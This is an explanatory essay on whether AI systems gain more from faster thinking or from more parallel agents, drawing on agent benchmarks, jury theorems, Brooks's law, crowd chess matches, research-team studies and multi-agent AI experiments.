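A mind that only thinks faster has the same ideas and blind spots as before, but it can make more attempts in the same time, which helps with some kinds of mistakes. Liang calculates that if each step of a task succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a hundred steps in a row succeed only 0.6% of the time. A mind that can recognise a success would need about 170 attempts on average, and at 100 times human speed these would take less than twice as long as one attempt by a person. But if it fails because it misunderstands the problem, more attempts will probably fail for the same reason.

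Long sessions with AI agents show how current models use the extra thinking that more speed would allow. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents, built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, up to 100 million tokens for each of fourteen open-ended programming and research problems. They compared solutions by Elo rating, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts provide a baseline. If one batch has ten times as many attempts as another, the odds are ten to one that it contains the best attempt, so making ten times as many attempts always gains 400 points.

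The agents kept improving throughout. At first, several gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so they were building on their earlier work. By the end, all were gaining less than that and would have done better to start afresh. On one packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, which means they would find the better solution about 82% of the time. They also beat ten short sessions by 355 points. Liu, Mang and colleagues suspect that an agent commits early to one approach, which then becomes increasingly hard to abandon, but they did not test this directly.

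The best human contestants showed the opposite pattern in programming contests of 10 to 14 days, with each doubling of their time bringing a larger gain than the one before. In one contest, the top ten overtook the agents after a few days. The comparison is somewhat biased in people's favor, because it includes only those who finished near the top, and a late breakthrough is one way to finish there.

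Agents also leave much of their time unused. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, analysed runs on two benchmarks of long engineering tasks. On the first, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after a third of its time. On the second, 77% ended before the deadline. Comparable runs that continued gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on the first benchmark and 7.2 on the second, so progress was still possible when agents stopped. Early stopping explained 28% of the late slowdown on the first benchmark, and slower progress by the agents still working explained the rest. Replacing a working run with a fresh one after a tenth of the time lowered scores by over 5 points on each benchmark. Even after an agent had gone 30% of its time without progress, continuing beat a fresh run by 6.2 points on the first benchmark. Fresh runs helped when they used the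 time left after an agent stopped early, adding 4.4 points on the first benchmark and 3.5 on the second.

In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents on AI research tasks typically stopped making progress after about nine hours and then spent much of their effort on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments. One agent in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tried six approaches and ruled them all out within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left but never changed its approach again. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared nine agents and found no sign that longer runs led to better research papers, but it did not vary the time limit experimentally.

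Other agents use extra time better. On 188 programming problems, the agent in *AREX-2* (2026) kept improving for the full five hours allowed, while two DeepSeek models stopped improving after two and three hours. The agent in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) started more slowly than two rivals, probably because it spent the first hours planning, but it kept improving after they levelled off. How long extra time stays useful therefore depends on the model and how its developers organise its work.

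How much faster thinking helps also depends on whether the task requires gathering new evidence. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent had to write tasks of a suitable difficulty for another AI model, and it did better with 180 minutes than with 45. The extra time helped because the agent had to run the other model on each draft to learn how hard it was, and then adjust the draft. An agent that thought faster would still have had to wait for those runs.

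## What do human groups gain from more members?

Extra members give a group more judgements to pool and more people to share the work. How much the group gains depends on whether its members make different mistakes and how much time they spend coordinating.

### Majority votes

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out the effect of pooling judgements. Suppose a group votes on a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and each member is correct 60% of the time, independently of the others. In a group of three, all are correct 21.6% of the time and exactly two are correct 43.2%, so the majority is correct 64.8% of the time. With 101 members, the majority is correct about 98% of the time.

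Condorcet's *jury theorem* states that if members vote independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. This happens because the share of correct votes in a large group settles close to each member's own chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, about 60% of the votes will be correct, which is a comfortable majority. Even members who are right only 51% of the time produce a majority that is right about 58% of the time with 101 voters and 98% with 10,001. If each member's chance is below one half, adding members makes the majority less reliable. With 101 members who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

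### Shared mistakes

Real votes are rarely independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another, but they have still heard the same witnesses, and may hold the same assumptions and sit in the same hot room. If one juror is wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

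The effect is easiest to calculate for averages. Suppose N people each estimate a quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the group's average is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If N people make equally accurate estimates whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average has the same variance as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent estimates. This number approaches 1/ρ as N grows. With ρ = 0.2, ten people are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and no group is equivalent to more than five. Votes behave similarly. In a standard statistical model of correlated votes with the same ρ, an unlimited crowd whose members are each right 60% of the time reaches the right answer about 67% of the time, compared with 68% for five independent voters.

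Misleading evidence similarly limits how accurate a large jury can be. Suppose the evidence is good in 90% of trials, where each juror is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the other 10%, where each is right only 30% of the time. A single juror is right in 66% of all trials. A very large jury is right in almost every trial with good evidence and wrong in almost every trial with misleading evidence, so it is right in about 90% overall. Adding jurors cannot raise its accuracy above 90%, but new evidence from another witness might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore accepts that larger groups tend to be more reliable but rejects the idea that huge ones are infallible.

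Correlation between voters' errors does less harm if it stays local. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a crowd using a suitable voting rule still converges on the truth if the average covariance between voters (how much their errors move together) becomes small as the crowd grows. This would not happen if everyone read the same newspaper, but it could if people were influenced only by a few friends, since most pairs of voters in a large population are strangers.

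A larger group can do worse than a small one. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) used two simple models in which people can rely on several cues, some of them shared. Accuracy rose steadily with group size in only a minority of the environments. In the rest, a limited, often small, group did best. A large group reliably follows a cue that most members share, even when it is wrong, while a small group sometimes avoids the error because most of its members happen to have relied on something else.

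### Diversity and ability

One remedy is to recruit people who make different mistakes. Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that such differences can matter more than talent. They gave each of 2,000 points on a circle a random value and simulated agents searching for a high one. Every agent had its own three step sizes, such as 2, 7 and 11. It moved whenever one of these steps led to a higher value and stopped when none did. In a team, when one agent stopped, the others could continue from that point. Teams of ten random agents scored about two points higher, on a 100-point scale, than teams of the ten best. The best agents tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places.

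Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random team drawn from a large enough pool beats a team of the pool's best performers. One condition is that whenever a solution falls short of the best, some type of agent can improve it.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem's assumptions practically contain its conclusion. In a large enough pool, the best type of agent appears many times, so the team of top performers consists of identical agents and gets stuck wherever one of them would. The random team is large enough to include every type, so by assumption one of its members can always make progress. The theorem therefore compares a single method with all methods combined. Thompson also showed that the theorem was false as first stated and needed an extra assumption.

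Her criticism doesn't rule out a narrower claim, that a less able newcomer with a different method can add more to a team than another copy of an expert it already has. Identical experts make the same errors, so a team of them does no better than one. But the simulation favours diversity, because on a circle of random values an agent's skill at one problem hardly carries over to the next. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, changed the model so that neighbouring points had similar values. Skill then carried over, and when the values varied smoothly enough, teams of top performers beat diverse teams.

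### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which is known as Brooks's law. Someone has to divide the work again, experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more people to talk to. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible links between pairs, so five people have 10, ten have 45 and fifty have 1,225.

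Suppose each member spends 2% of the working week, about 50 minutes, meeting separately with each other member. In a group of n, each person has 1 − 0.02(n − 1) of the week left for work. Total output peaks at 25 or 26 people, who together do as much work as 13 people with no meetings. At 51 people, meetings fill the whole week and output falls to zero.

Organisations limit the number of communication links by restricting who has to talk to whom. Twenty-five people have 300 possible links, but if they form five teams of five, and only the team leaders talk across teams, they need 60. However, what one team learns reaches the others only if its leader recognises that it matters. Brooks's law also applies specifically to late projects. If a project has years left, newcomers have time to contribute more work than their training took up.

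### Experiments with small groups

A group working together can outperform the best of the same number of people working separately. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), participants had to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers. In each trial, they proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, and then tested a guess. Groups of three solved the problems in fewer trials than the best of three people working alone. Groups of four and five also beat the best of four and five individuals, but did no better than groups of three.

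In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley and colleagues tested whether some groups are better than others at tasks in general. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a single factor, general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, and finally played checkers against a computer. One factor explained 43% of the variation in scores on the earlier tasks, and it correlated with the checkers results at 0.52. Members' average intelligence correlated with those results at only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance.

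A second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, gave a similar figure, 44%. The groups' final task was a design problem, which 63 other people did alone. Intelligence predicted how well these individuals did, but a group's average intelligence did not significantly predict how well it did. Groups scored higher on the collective factor if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking.

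Other researchers dispute how much this factor explains. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-analysed six samples and concluded that it explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They added that participants who made little effort may have inflated the correlations. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) published a reply. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, found strong support for a general factor across 22 studies with 1,356 groups. The best predictor of a group's score was how its members worked together, followed by their skill.

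In *High-performing teams* (2024), Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out that all 22 studies came from the same research programme, and that most of the studies left out reached different conclusions. In one of these, by Bates and Gupta, the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Rowe and colleagues' own experiment favoured two factors over one, but it had only 29 groups. An earlier meta-analysis, *g versus c*, put the correlation between the collective factor and performance on other group tasks at 0.26, so the factor accounts for about 7% of the differences in performance. Woolley herself has since refined the theory with Kommol and Riedl. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), they found that a model with separate components for memory, attention and reasoning fits the same 22 studies better than the alternatives they tried.

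Organisation therefore seems to affect how well a small group performs, but these studies don't establish that members' ability hardly matters. They also don't show what happens in large groups, since the 1,356 groups averaged about four members.

### Kasparov and Carlsen versus the World

Two online chess matches set far larger groups against exceptional players. In 1999, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played White against the World, a team that anyone could join. The team had a day for each move and played the one with the most votes. Microsoft, which hosted the match, counted more than 50,000 voters over four months, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but said he had often been unable to tell who was ahead.

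Four young chess stars each recommended a move to the World team, and strong players and chess clubs offered their own analysis. Members used chess programs and discussed the game on a bulletin board, which Kasparov could read. He also had advisers and programs. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that 90–95% of voters saw only the official recommendations, and that 10 to 20 people emerged as the regular unofficial analysts.

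In *Kasparov versus the World*, the physicist Michael Nielsen gives much of the credit to fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, one of the four advisers. She collected the best ideas from the discussion board and from stronger players, and published them as a tree of possible moves and replies, so that others didn't have to reanalyze lines already known to fail. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended. An earlier World team with a different system had lost badly to another former champion, Anatoly Karpov.

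A reader of Nielsen's essay replied that a few experts had done the work and the rest had followed. He put Kasparov only about 150 rating points above the strongest grandmaster helping Krush. A player rated 150 points lower scores about 30% of the points in ordinary games, and having a day per move probably narrows the gap. The reader also explained why thousands of weak voters did little harm. If half of 5,000 voters choose at random among 30 legal moves, each move gets only about 83 of their votes, and the other half still decide the result.

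Poor coordination contributed to the World's defeat. On move 51 a weaker move narrowly won the vote, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. After Microsoft said this was impossible, one team member showed that he could cast 5% of the votes by himself. On move 52, two other advisers' choice narrowly beat Krush's. Later analysis suggested that the World missed a chance to draw on move 54. On move 58 an email failure delayed Krush's advice, and voters chose a move that analysts on the bulletin board knew would lose quickly.

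In 2025, more than 143,000 people played together against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, on the website Chess.com and drew in 32 moves. The site had expected him to win by a wide margin, according to AP's *Chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen is forced into a draw*. Voters again had 24 hours for each move, with advice from five coaches. The pieces started in a random arrangement, so nobody could rely on memorised openings. The site's reporter TarjeiJS gives a total of 508,000 votes in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. That is about 16,000 votes per move, or about one player in nine.

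Some mistakes tempted many voters at once. On move 5, 35% chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece, and it came second, losing by only 700 votes. In *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, describes a tempting pawn advance that kept taking an early lead in the voting. Discussion, analysis and jokes persuaded voters to reject it several times, once by about 600 votes, but it won on move 12. It turned out to be a decent move, which surprised Carlsen. The team then started agreeing in advance on replies to Carlsen's likely moves and voting for them early, so that later voters would follow. This made the votes less independent, but it let the best-informed members steer them.

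The matches show that a well-organised crowd can play far above the level of its typical member, but they do not isolate the effect of numbers, because nobody tried the same coaches and analysts without the crowd. Other matches show no clear link between the size of the crowd and the result. *Magnus Vs. The World Hits 100,000 Participants* lists a win by the former champion Viswanathan Anand over nearly 70,000 people in 2024, and a draw in 2002 between an eleven-year-old Carlsen and the readers of a Norwegian newspaper, whose site attracted nearly 300,000 people. Computers also complicate the comparison, because in 2025 a program on a phone could beat Carlsen and organisers could hardly stop every voter from consulting one, though the near-disaster on move 5 suggests that most did not.

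### Large and small research teams

Research teams have no opponent to beat, so Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans judged them by how later researchers used their work. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), they analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Their measure of disruption for a paper is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. D is close to 1 if the paper replaces the work it was based on, and close to −1 if it extends that work, so that later authors cite both.

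Larger teams produced less disruptive work in all three fields. They built on more recent and more popular ideas, and other researchers noticed their work sooner. Small teams drew on older ideas, and their work took longer to succeed, if it succeeded at all. Differences in topic explained only a small part of this, and the same people produced less disruptive work when they moved to a larger team.

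One weakness of the measure is that a long reference list lowers D by giving later authors more chances to cite one of the references. Scientists also don't join large or small teams at random. A scientist with an odd idea may find few collaborators, while a particle detector needs hundreds of people from the start. The results therefore support the claim that large and small teams do different kinds of work more strongly than the claim that splitting up a large team would make its members more original. Much of the work science needs is also the extension of known ideas.

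### Average scientists and exceptional ones

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that experimental science owes much of its progress to mediocre people, each doing a narrow piece of work. Sociologists later named this view the *Ortega hypothesis*. If it is right, a civilisation could speed up science by adding average scientists.

Citation studies suggest that adding more scientists may do little to speed up science. Jonathan and Stephen Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, found that physicists mostly cited the work of a small minority of their colleagues, and suggested that science might progress as fast with far fewer people. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, tested whether the best work rests on a broad base of ordinary work in the life, health, physical and social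 sciences. If it did, one would expect highly cited papers and papers of middling impact to cite highly cited work about equally often, but the highly cited papers did so more often.

However, citations record credit, which may be more concentrated than contributions. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* argued that scientists cite papers largely because others have already cited them. The same participant said that James Watson and Francis Crick became famous for finding the structure of DNA although several other groups were close, so science would have lost only months without them. Citations also miss much of what average scientists do, such as teaching, maintaining instruments and ruling out ideas that fail. The citation evidence counts against the claim that average scientists produce most of the ideas others build on, but it does not show that leading scientists could do without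 average ones.

### The parallelisation penalty

Economists summarise the gain from extra researchers with a number, λ, such that N researchers working at the same time make N^λ times as much progress as one. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. A lower λ means that they partly duplicate or obstruct one another's work, a loss called the *parallelisation penalty*.

| λ | Progress with 2 times the researchers | With 10 times | With 1,000,000 times |
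|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 32 |

Economists have not agreed on a value for λ. In a 1993 study of patents and research spending, Samuel Kortum put the usual estimates of how strongly patents respond to spending at 0.1 to 0.6. An estimate of 0.5 would mean that 10% more spending yields about 5% more patents. But patents differ greatly in value, and a firm may patent more or less of what it discovers. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues assumed a λ of 1 in the main calculations of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020).

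Ideas also get harder to find over time, which looks much the same in the data as crowding. The participant in *Superintelligence 5* who saw no thousand Mozarts also estimated, from four lists of major advances, that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Either crowding or harder problems could explain the fall. Another participant had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The early experiments that won a Nobel Prize were fairly simple, and each later one was much harder than the last.

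A simple growth model shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. In it, technology A grows at a rate proportional to L^λ / A^β, where L is the number of researchers, λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A grows at a steady rate, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Bloom and colleagues found that the density of computer chips grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%. This makes β one fifth of λ, but a λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits the data as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1. Telling them apart would require a sudden change in the number of researchers.

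The uncertainty about λ matters little for small changes but a great deal for large ones. MegaEarth, Bostrom's imaginary planet with a million times our population, would at first progress 32 times as fast as we do if λ is 0.25, and 32,000 times as fast if it is 0.75. The chip data cover only an 18-fold increase in research effort over more than forty years.

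## What do teams of AI agents gain from more agents?

A team of AI agents usually finishes a task that divides well sooner than one agent would, and it often scores a little higher. Most of the improvement in score comes from the extra thinking, since a single agent that writes as many tokens as the whole team gets most of the same improvement, but it takes about three times as long as the team.

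### How an agent team works

In a typical team, a lead agent receives the task, splits it into parts and starts other copies of the model to work on them. Each copy has its own *context*, the text it can take into account at one time, which includes its instructions and a record of its work so far. The copies pass results to one another in messages or through shared files. The lead usually merges the parts at the end. If two agents have changed the same piece of a program in incompatible ways, the lead has to notice the conflict and fix it.

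Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes three versions of this arrangement. In the simplest, the lead only starts helpers and waits for all of them to return, so one slow helper holds up the whole task. In a looser version, the lead keeps working while up to four helpers run, and all of them can exchange messages. The third is a fixed team of three or five agents that all see the full task from the start, and one of them coordinates the work and hands in the answer. On programming tasks, each member of the fixed team edits its own copy of the code, and the team combines the changes with Git, a tool human programmers use for the same purpose.

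Teams of AI agents avoid some of the delays that slow human groups. A new copy starts with all the lead agent's skills, so it needs to be told about the task but not trained. Agents can also share information quickly, because models read much faster than they write. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) estimated the running time of teams by assuming that a model reads 15,000 tokens a second and writes 50. At those rates, a 3,000-token report takes a minute to write and a fifth of a second to read, so sending it to eight agents takes hardly longer than sending it to one. In that system, an agent can also read the complete record of a teammate's work, whereas a human has to rely on what a colleague remembers to write down.

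Separate contexts are another advantage. The model in *Avalon-M1* can hold about 131,000 tokens, or roughly 98,000 words. Shortly before it reaches this limit, the software replaces the older part of its record with a summary of at most 12,000 tokens, and details get lost. Nine agents have nine such contexts, so they can keep much more evidence without summarizing it. Katja Grace argues that one fast mind can do whatever a group can, but this requires the fast mind to store everything the group's members would know, which a single agent today often can't do.

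Copies of a model run on the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Giving them different instructions and evidence makes them less alike, but doesn't let them produce ideas that the model is incapable of producing. By the formula for correlated errors, if the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand of their estimates would be no more accurate than averaging two independent ones. Developers can reduce the overlap by mixing different models, but the mixed team that Xu and colleagues tried did no better than a team using only the stronger model.

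### Dependent steps and crowded teams

How much time a team saves depends on how many parts of the task have to wait for others. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured this with teams of one to five agents on three programming jobs: writing a library of mathematical functions, analysing data and drawing a picture in code. Each job had twenty parts. In the most parallel version, 18 were independent. In a mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each needed the one before, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. The researchers assigned the parts in advance, so the agents lost no time deciding who would do what.

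Amdahl's law, with agents in place of processors, limits five agents to 3.6 times the speed of one on the parallel jobs, 1.7 times on the mixed ones and 1.2 times on the serial ones. Teams gained less on the mixed jobs than on the parallel ones, and almost nothing on the serial ones. Even on the parallel jobs, they were typically only about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, significantly below the limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of this shortfall, and teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear shortfall. When the agents had to choose their own parts of the job, they also ran into problems that engineers know from networks of computers, such as conflicting edits and time lost to messages.

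A task that looks divisible can also stop being divisible partway through. Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had sixteen agents build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for the processor. According to Zarov and colleagues, progress stalled when the agents all ran into the same large bug. Agents can fix separate small bugs in parallel, but most of them get in one another's way when they all work on one large bug.

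Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the best team size by having teams of 1 to 32 agents write web applications, such as an online shop or a library catalogue. Token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose again. Total token use rose throughout, and more than doubled between eight agents and sixteen. But the team that uses the fewest tokens per agent may not write the best software or finish first, so eight is not a general optimum.

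### Stronger agents and failing teams

The benefit of a team also depends on how good its members are. Yubin Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising agents in 260 configurations with the same tools and computation. Zarov and colleagues summarise the main result as showing that coordination helps less as the single agent gets stronger. We would expect this if teammates help mainly by catching errors, because a stronger agent leaves fewer errors to catch while the messages take as much computation as before. Part of the effect could also be arithmetic, since a team can add at most ten points to the score of an agent that gets 90% alone.

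Teams can also fail in ways that a single agent cannot. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of teams at work and identified fourteen kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Only misalignment between agents is specific to teams, since a lone agent can also work from bad instructions or submit unchecked work.

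Many apparent successes of teams come simply from more agents writing more tokens. In Tran and Kiela's tests with equal token budgets, teams had no advantage unless the budget was very small. But those tests used questions that require linking a few facts, so they don't show whether teams would help on tasks that take hours and involve tools, where there is far more work to divide.

### Avalon-M1

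The company General Reasoning made that comparison on longer tasks in *Avalon-M1*. Zarov and colleagues trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to work in teams. A lead agent called the CEO can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model, and gives each a role such as "Data Engineer". The agents share files and talk on a message board similar to an office chat program. In training, the researchers credited every agent with the team's total result, without working out who had contributed what. They also set a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five, to give agents a reason to work in parallel.

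The experiment then compared the trained team with an ordinary single agent and two other setups. In one, a single agent had to write as many tokens as the team before it could submit its answer. In the other, eight agents each attempted the whole task without exchanging messages, and another copy of the model then read their work and picked one answer. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, as many tokens as the 8-hire team | Eight separate agents | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires |
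|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench Advanced) | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 |
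| Changes to large programs (SWE-Bench Pro, hard) | 27.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 |

On the eleven benchmarks where the eight-hire team beat the ordinary single agent, one agent thinking for longer achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. Counting only benchmarks the team won favours the team. Across all fourteen benchmarks with a full comparison, the team scored an average of 4.1 points above the ordinary single agent, compared with 3.7 for the single agent with extra tokens and 3.3 for the eight separate agents.

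The results behind these averages varied widely by task. On olympiad proofs, longer thinking recovered nearly all of the gain. On hard-to-find facts it recovered only about a sixth, and the eight separate agents did best, because one of the eight searches often found the answer and the model could recognise it. The team had its clearest lead over both longer thinking and separate agents on professional work, which requires dividing a job and combining the results. On command-line tasks and changes to large programs, adding eight agents produced worse results than adding none.

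The team's main advantage was speed. With the same number of tokens, it took about a third as long as the single agent, for example 48 minutes instead of 132 for an olympiad proof, and 46 instead of 187 for a change to a large program. A single agent has to write all its tokens one after another, whereas only 26% to 50% of the team's tokens lay on the longest chain of dependent work. With the work divided that way, even unlimited extra agents could have made the thinking only two to four times faster. The eight separate agents took 1.8 times as long as the team because they had to wait for the slowest attempt and then for the selection.

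These times are calculated from the assumed reading and writing speeds plus the measured running time of tools. This makes the comparison fair by removing the effect of busy servers, but a user would see the full benefit only with enough hardware to run nine copies at full speed.

On short tasks, hiring other agents takes more effort than it saves. On medical questions that a single agent answered in under three minutes, the team took three times as long. On engineering and research problems with a twelve-hour limit, the single agent led for about the first 24 minutes, while the teams were still hiring and planning. Teams with two and four hires then overtook it and finished with 19.2 and 19.8 points out of 100, compared with 18.5 for the single agent. The team with eight hires finished with 18.1. These gaps are small, so the time at which the teams overtook the single agent is only approximate.

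Coordination took up 12% of working time when the CEO had one specialist and 30% when it had eight. If every agent had talked to every other, as in the simplest version of Brooks's argument, the share would have grown to 96% for the team of nine. The agents avoided this by forming a hierarchy. As training went on, the CEO increasingly hired a lead engineer for software projects, and teammates read the lead's record fifteen times as often as one another's. The lead also carried out twice as many building steps as other specialists and used only 6.5% of its actions for coordination, against 31% for the rest. Other agents tested and reviewed the work. Brooks had recommended much the same arrangement for human programmers under the name "surgical team".

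Zarov and colleagues also measured how output grew with the number of specialists, N. Lines of code rose in proportion to N^0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 for open-ended projects and 0.31 for those with a fixed specification, which limits how much code there is to write. The exponent resembles λ, the economists' measure of what extra researchers add, but should not be taken as an estimate of it, because lines of code are a poor measure of progress and N leaves out the CEO, who also works. With the CEO left out, even output exactly proportional to the size of the whole team would give an exponent of only about 0.73.

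Working in a team was partly a learned skill. Two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, ran in the same team software without this training. Each scored lower as a team of up to eight hires than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with average losses of 2.7 and 5.2 points. This may simply be because they lacked training with the software. Avalon-M1 may also be weaker as a single agent than it could be, because about 90% of its training tokens came from teams. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a second model on single-agent work alone. Such a model might have narrowed the team's small lead in scores, though it would still have written its tokens one at a time.

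### Anthropic's tests

Tests of stronger models show the same pattern. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a program it can run and the program's documentation, and has to write a working replacement without seeing the original code. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 166 such programs and found that three agents reached an average score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as one agent, when at best they could have been three times as fast. The scores converged towards the end of the runs, so the team used more tokens to reach about the same result sooner.

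On BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts, a team of five Claude agents answered 85.4% of questions correctly and a single agent 84.3%, but the team took a fifth of the time. Dividing the work may not explain all of that speed-up, because each team member could use at most a million tokens, while the single agent could use ten million and so could search for longer. When Anthropic compared individual questions, the speed-up depended on their difficulty. The team saved no time on questions that earlier Claude models had always answered, because an easy search ends before extra agents can contribute much. It was typically about three times as fast on questions those models had failed more than half the time.

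The highest score, 88.5%, came from the arrangement in which a lead agent starts helpers and waits for them. The lead had no token limit, so it is unclear how much of the result came from better organisation and how much from more thinking. According to Zarov and colleagues, Anthropic attributed most of the gain from an earlier research system, in which a lead directs parallel helpers, to the additional tokens.

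Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares teams of one to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks. Zarov and colleagues report that scores rose with the number of agents, but each addition helped less than the one before. One hundred-agent team had to translate mathematics into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The team had only messaging tools and no prescribed structure, yet about a dozen agents became sub-leads between the lead and everyone else. On a task about a knowledge base, agents running the same model kept a flat organisation. The higher scores are weak evidence that teamwork itself helps, because a hundred agents working for a day also do far more thinking than one.

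### The Navier–Stokes proof

The largest team so far produced a famous result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that this can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

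The work began on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. They had a new internal model, in training since 28 August, that was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and they set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups were assigned to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly a hundred agents then worked for about 50 hours and solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents from the other Millennium problems to it and gave them the Euler solution.

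People continued to steer the search. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's Codex software to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and put these into new instructions for the others. During the run, they also replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

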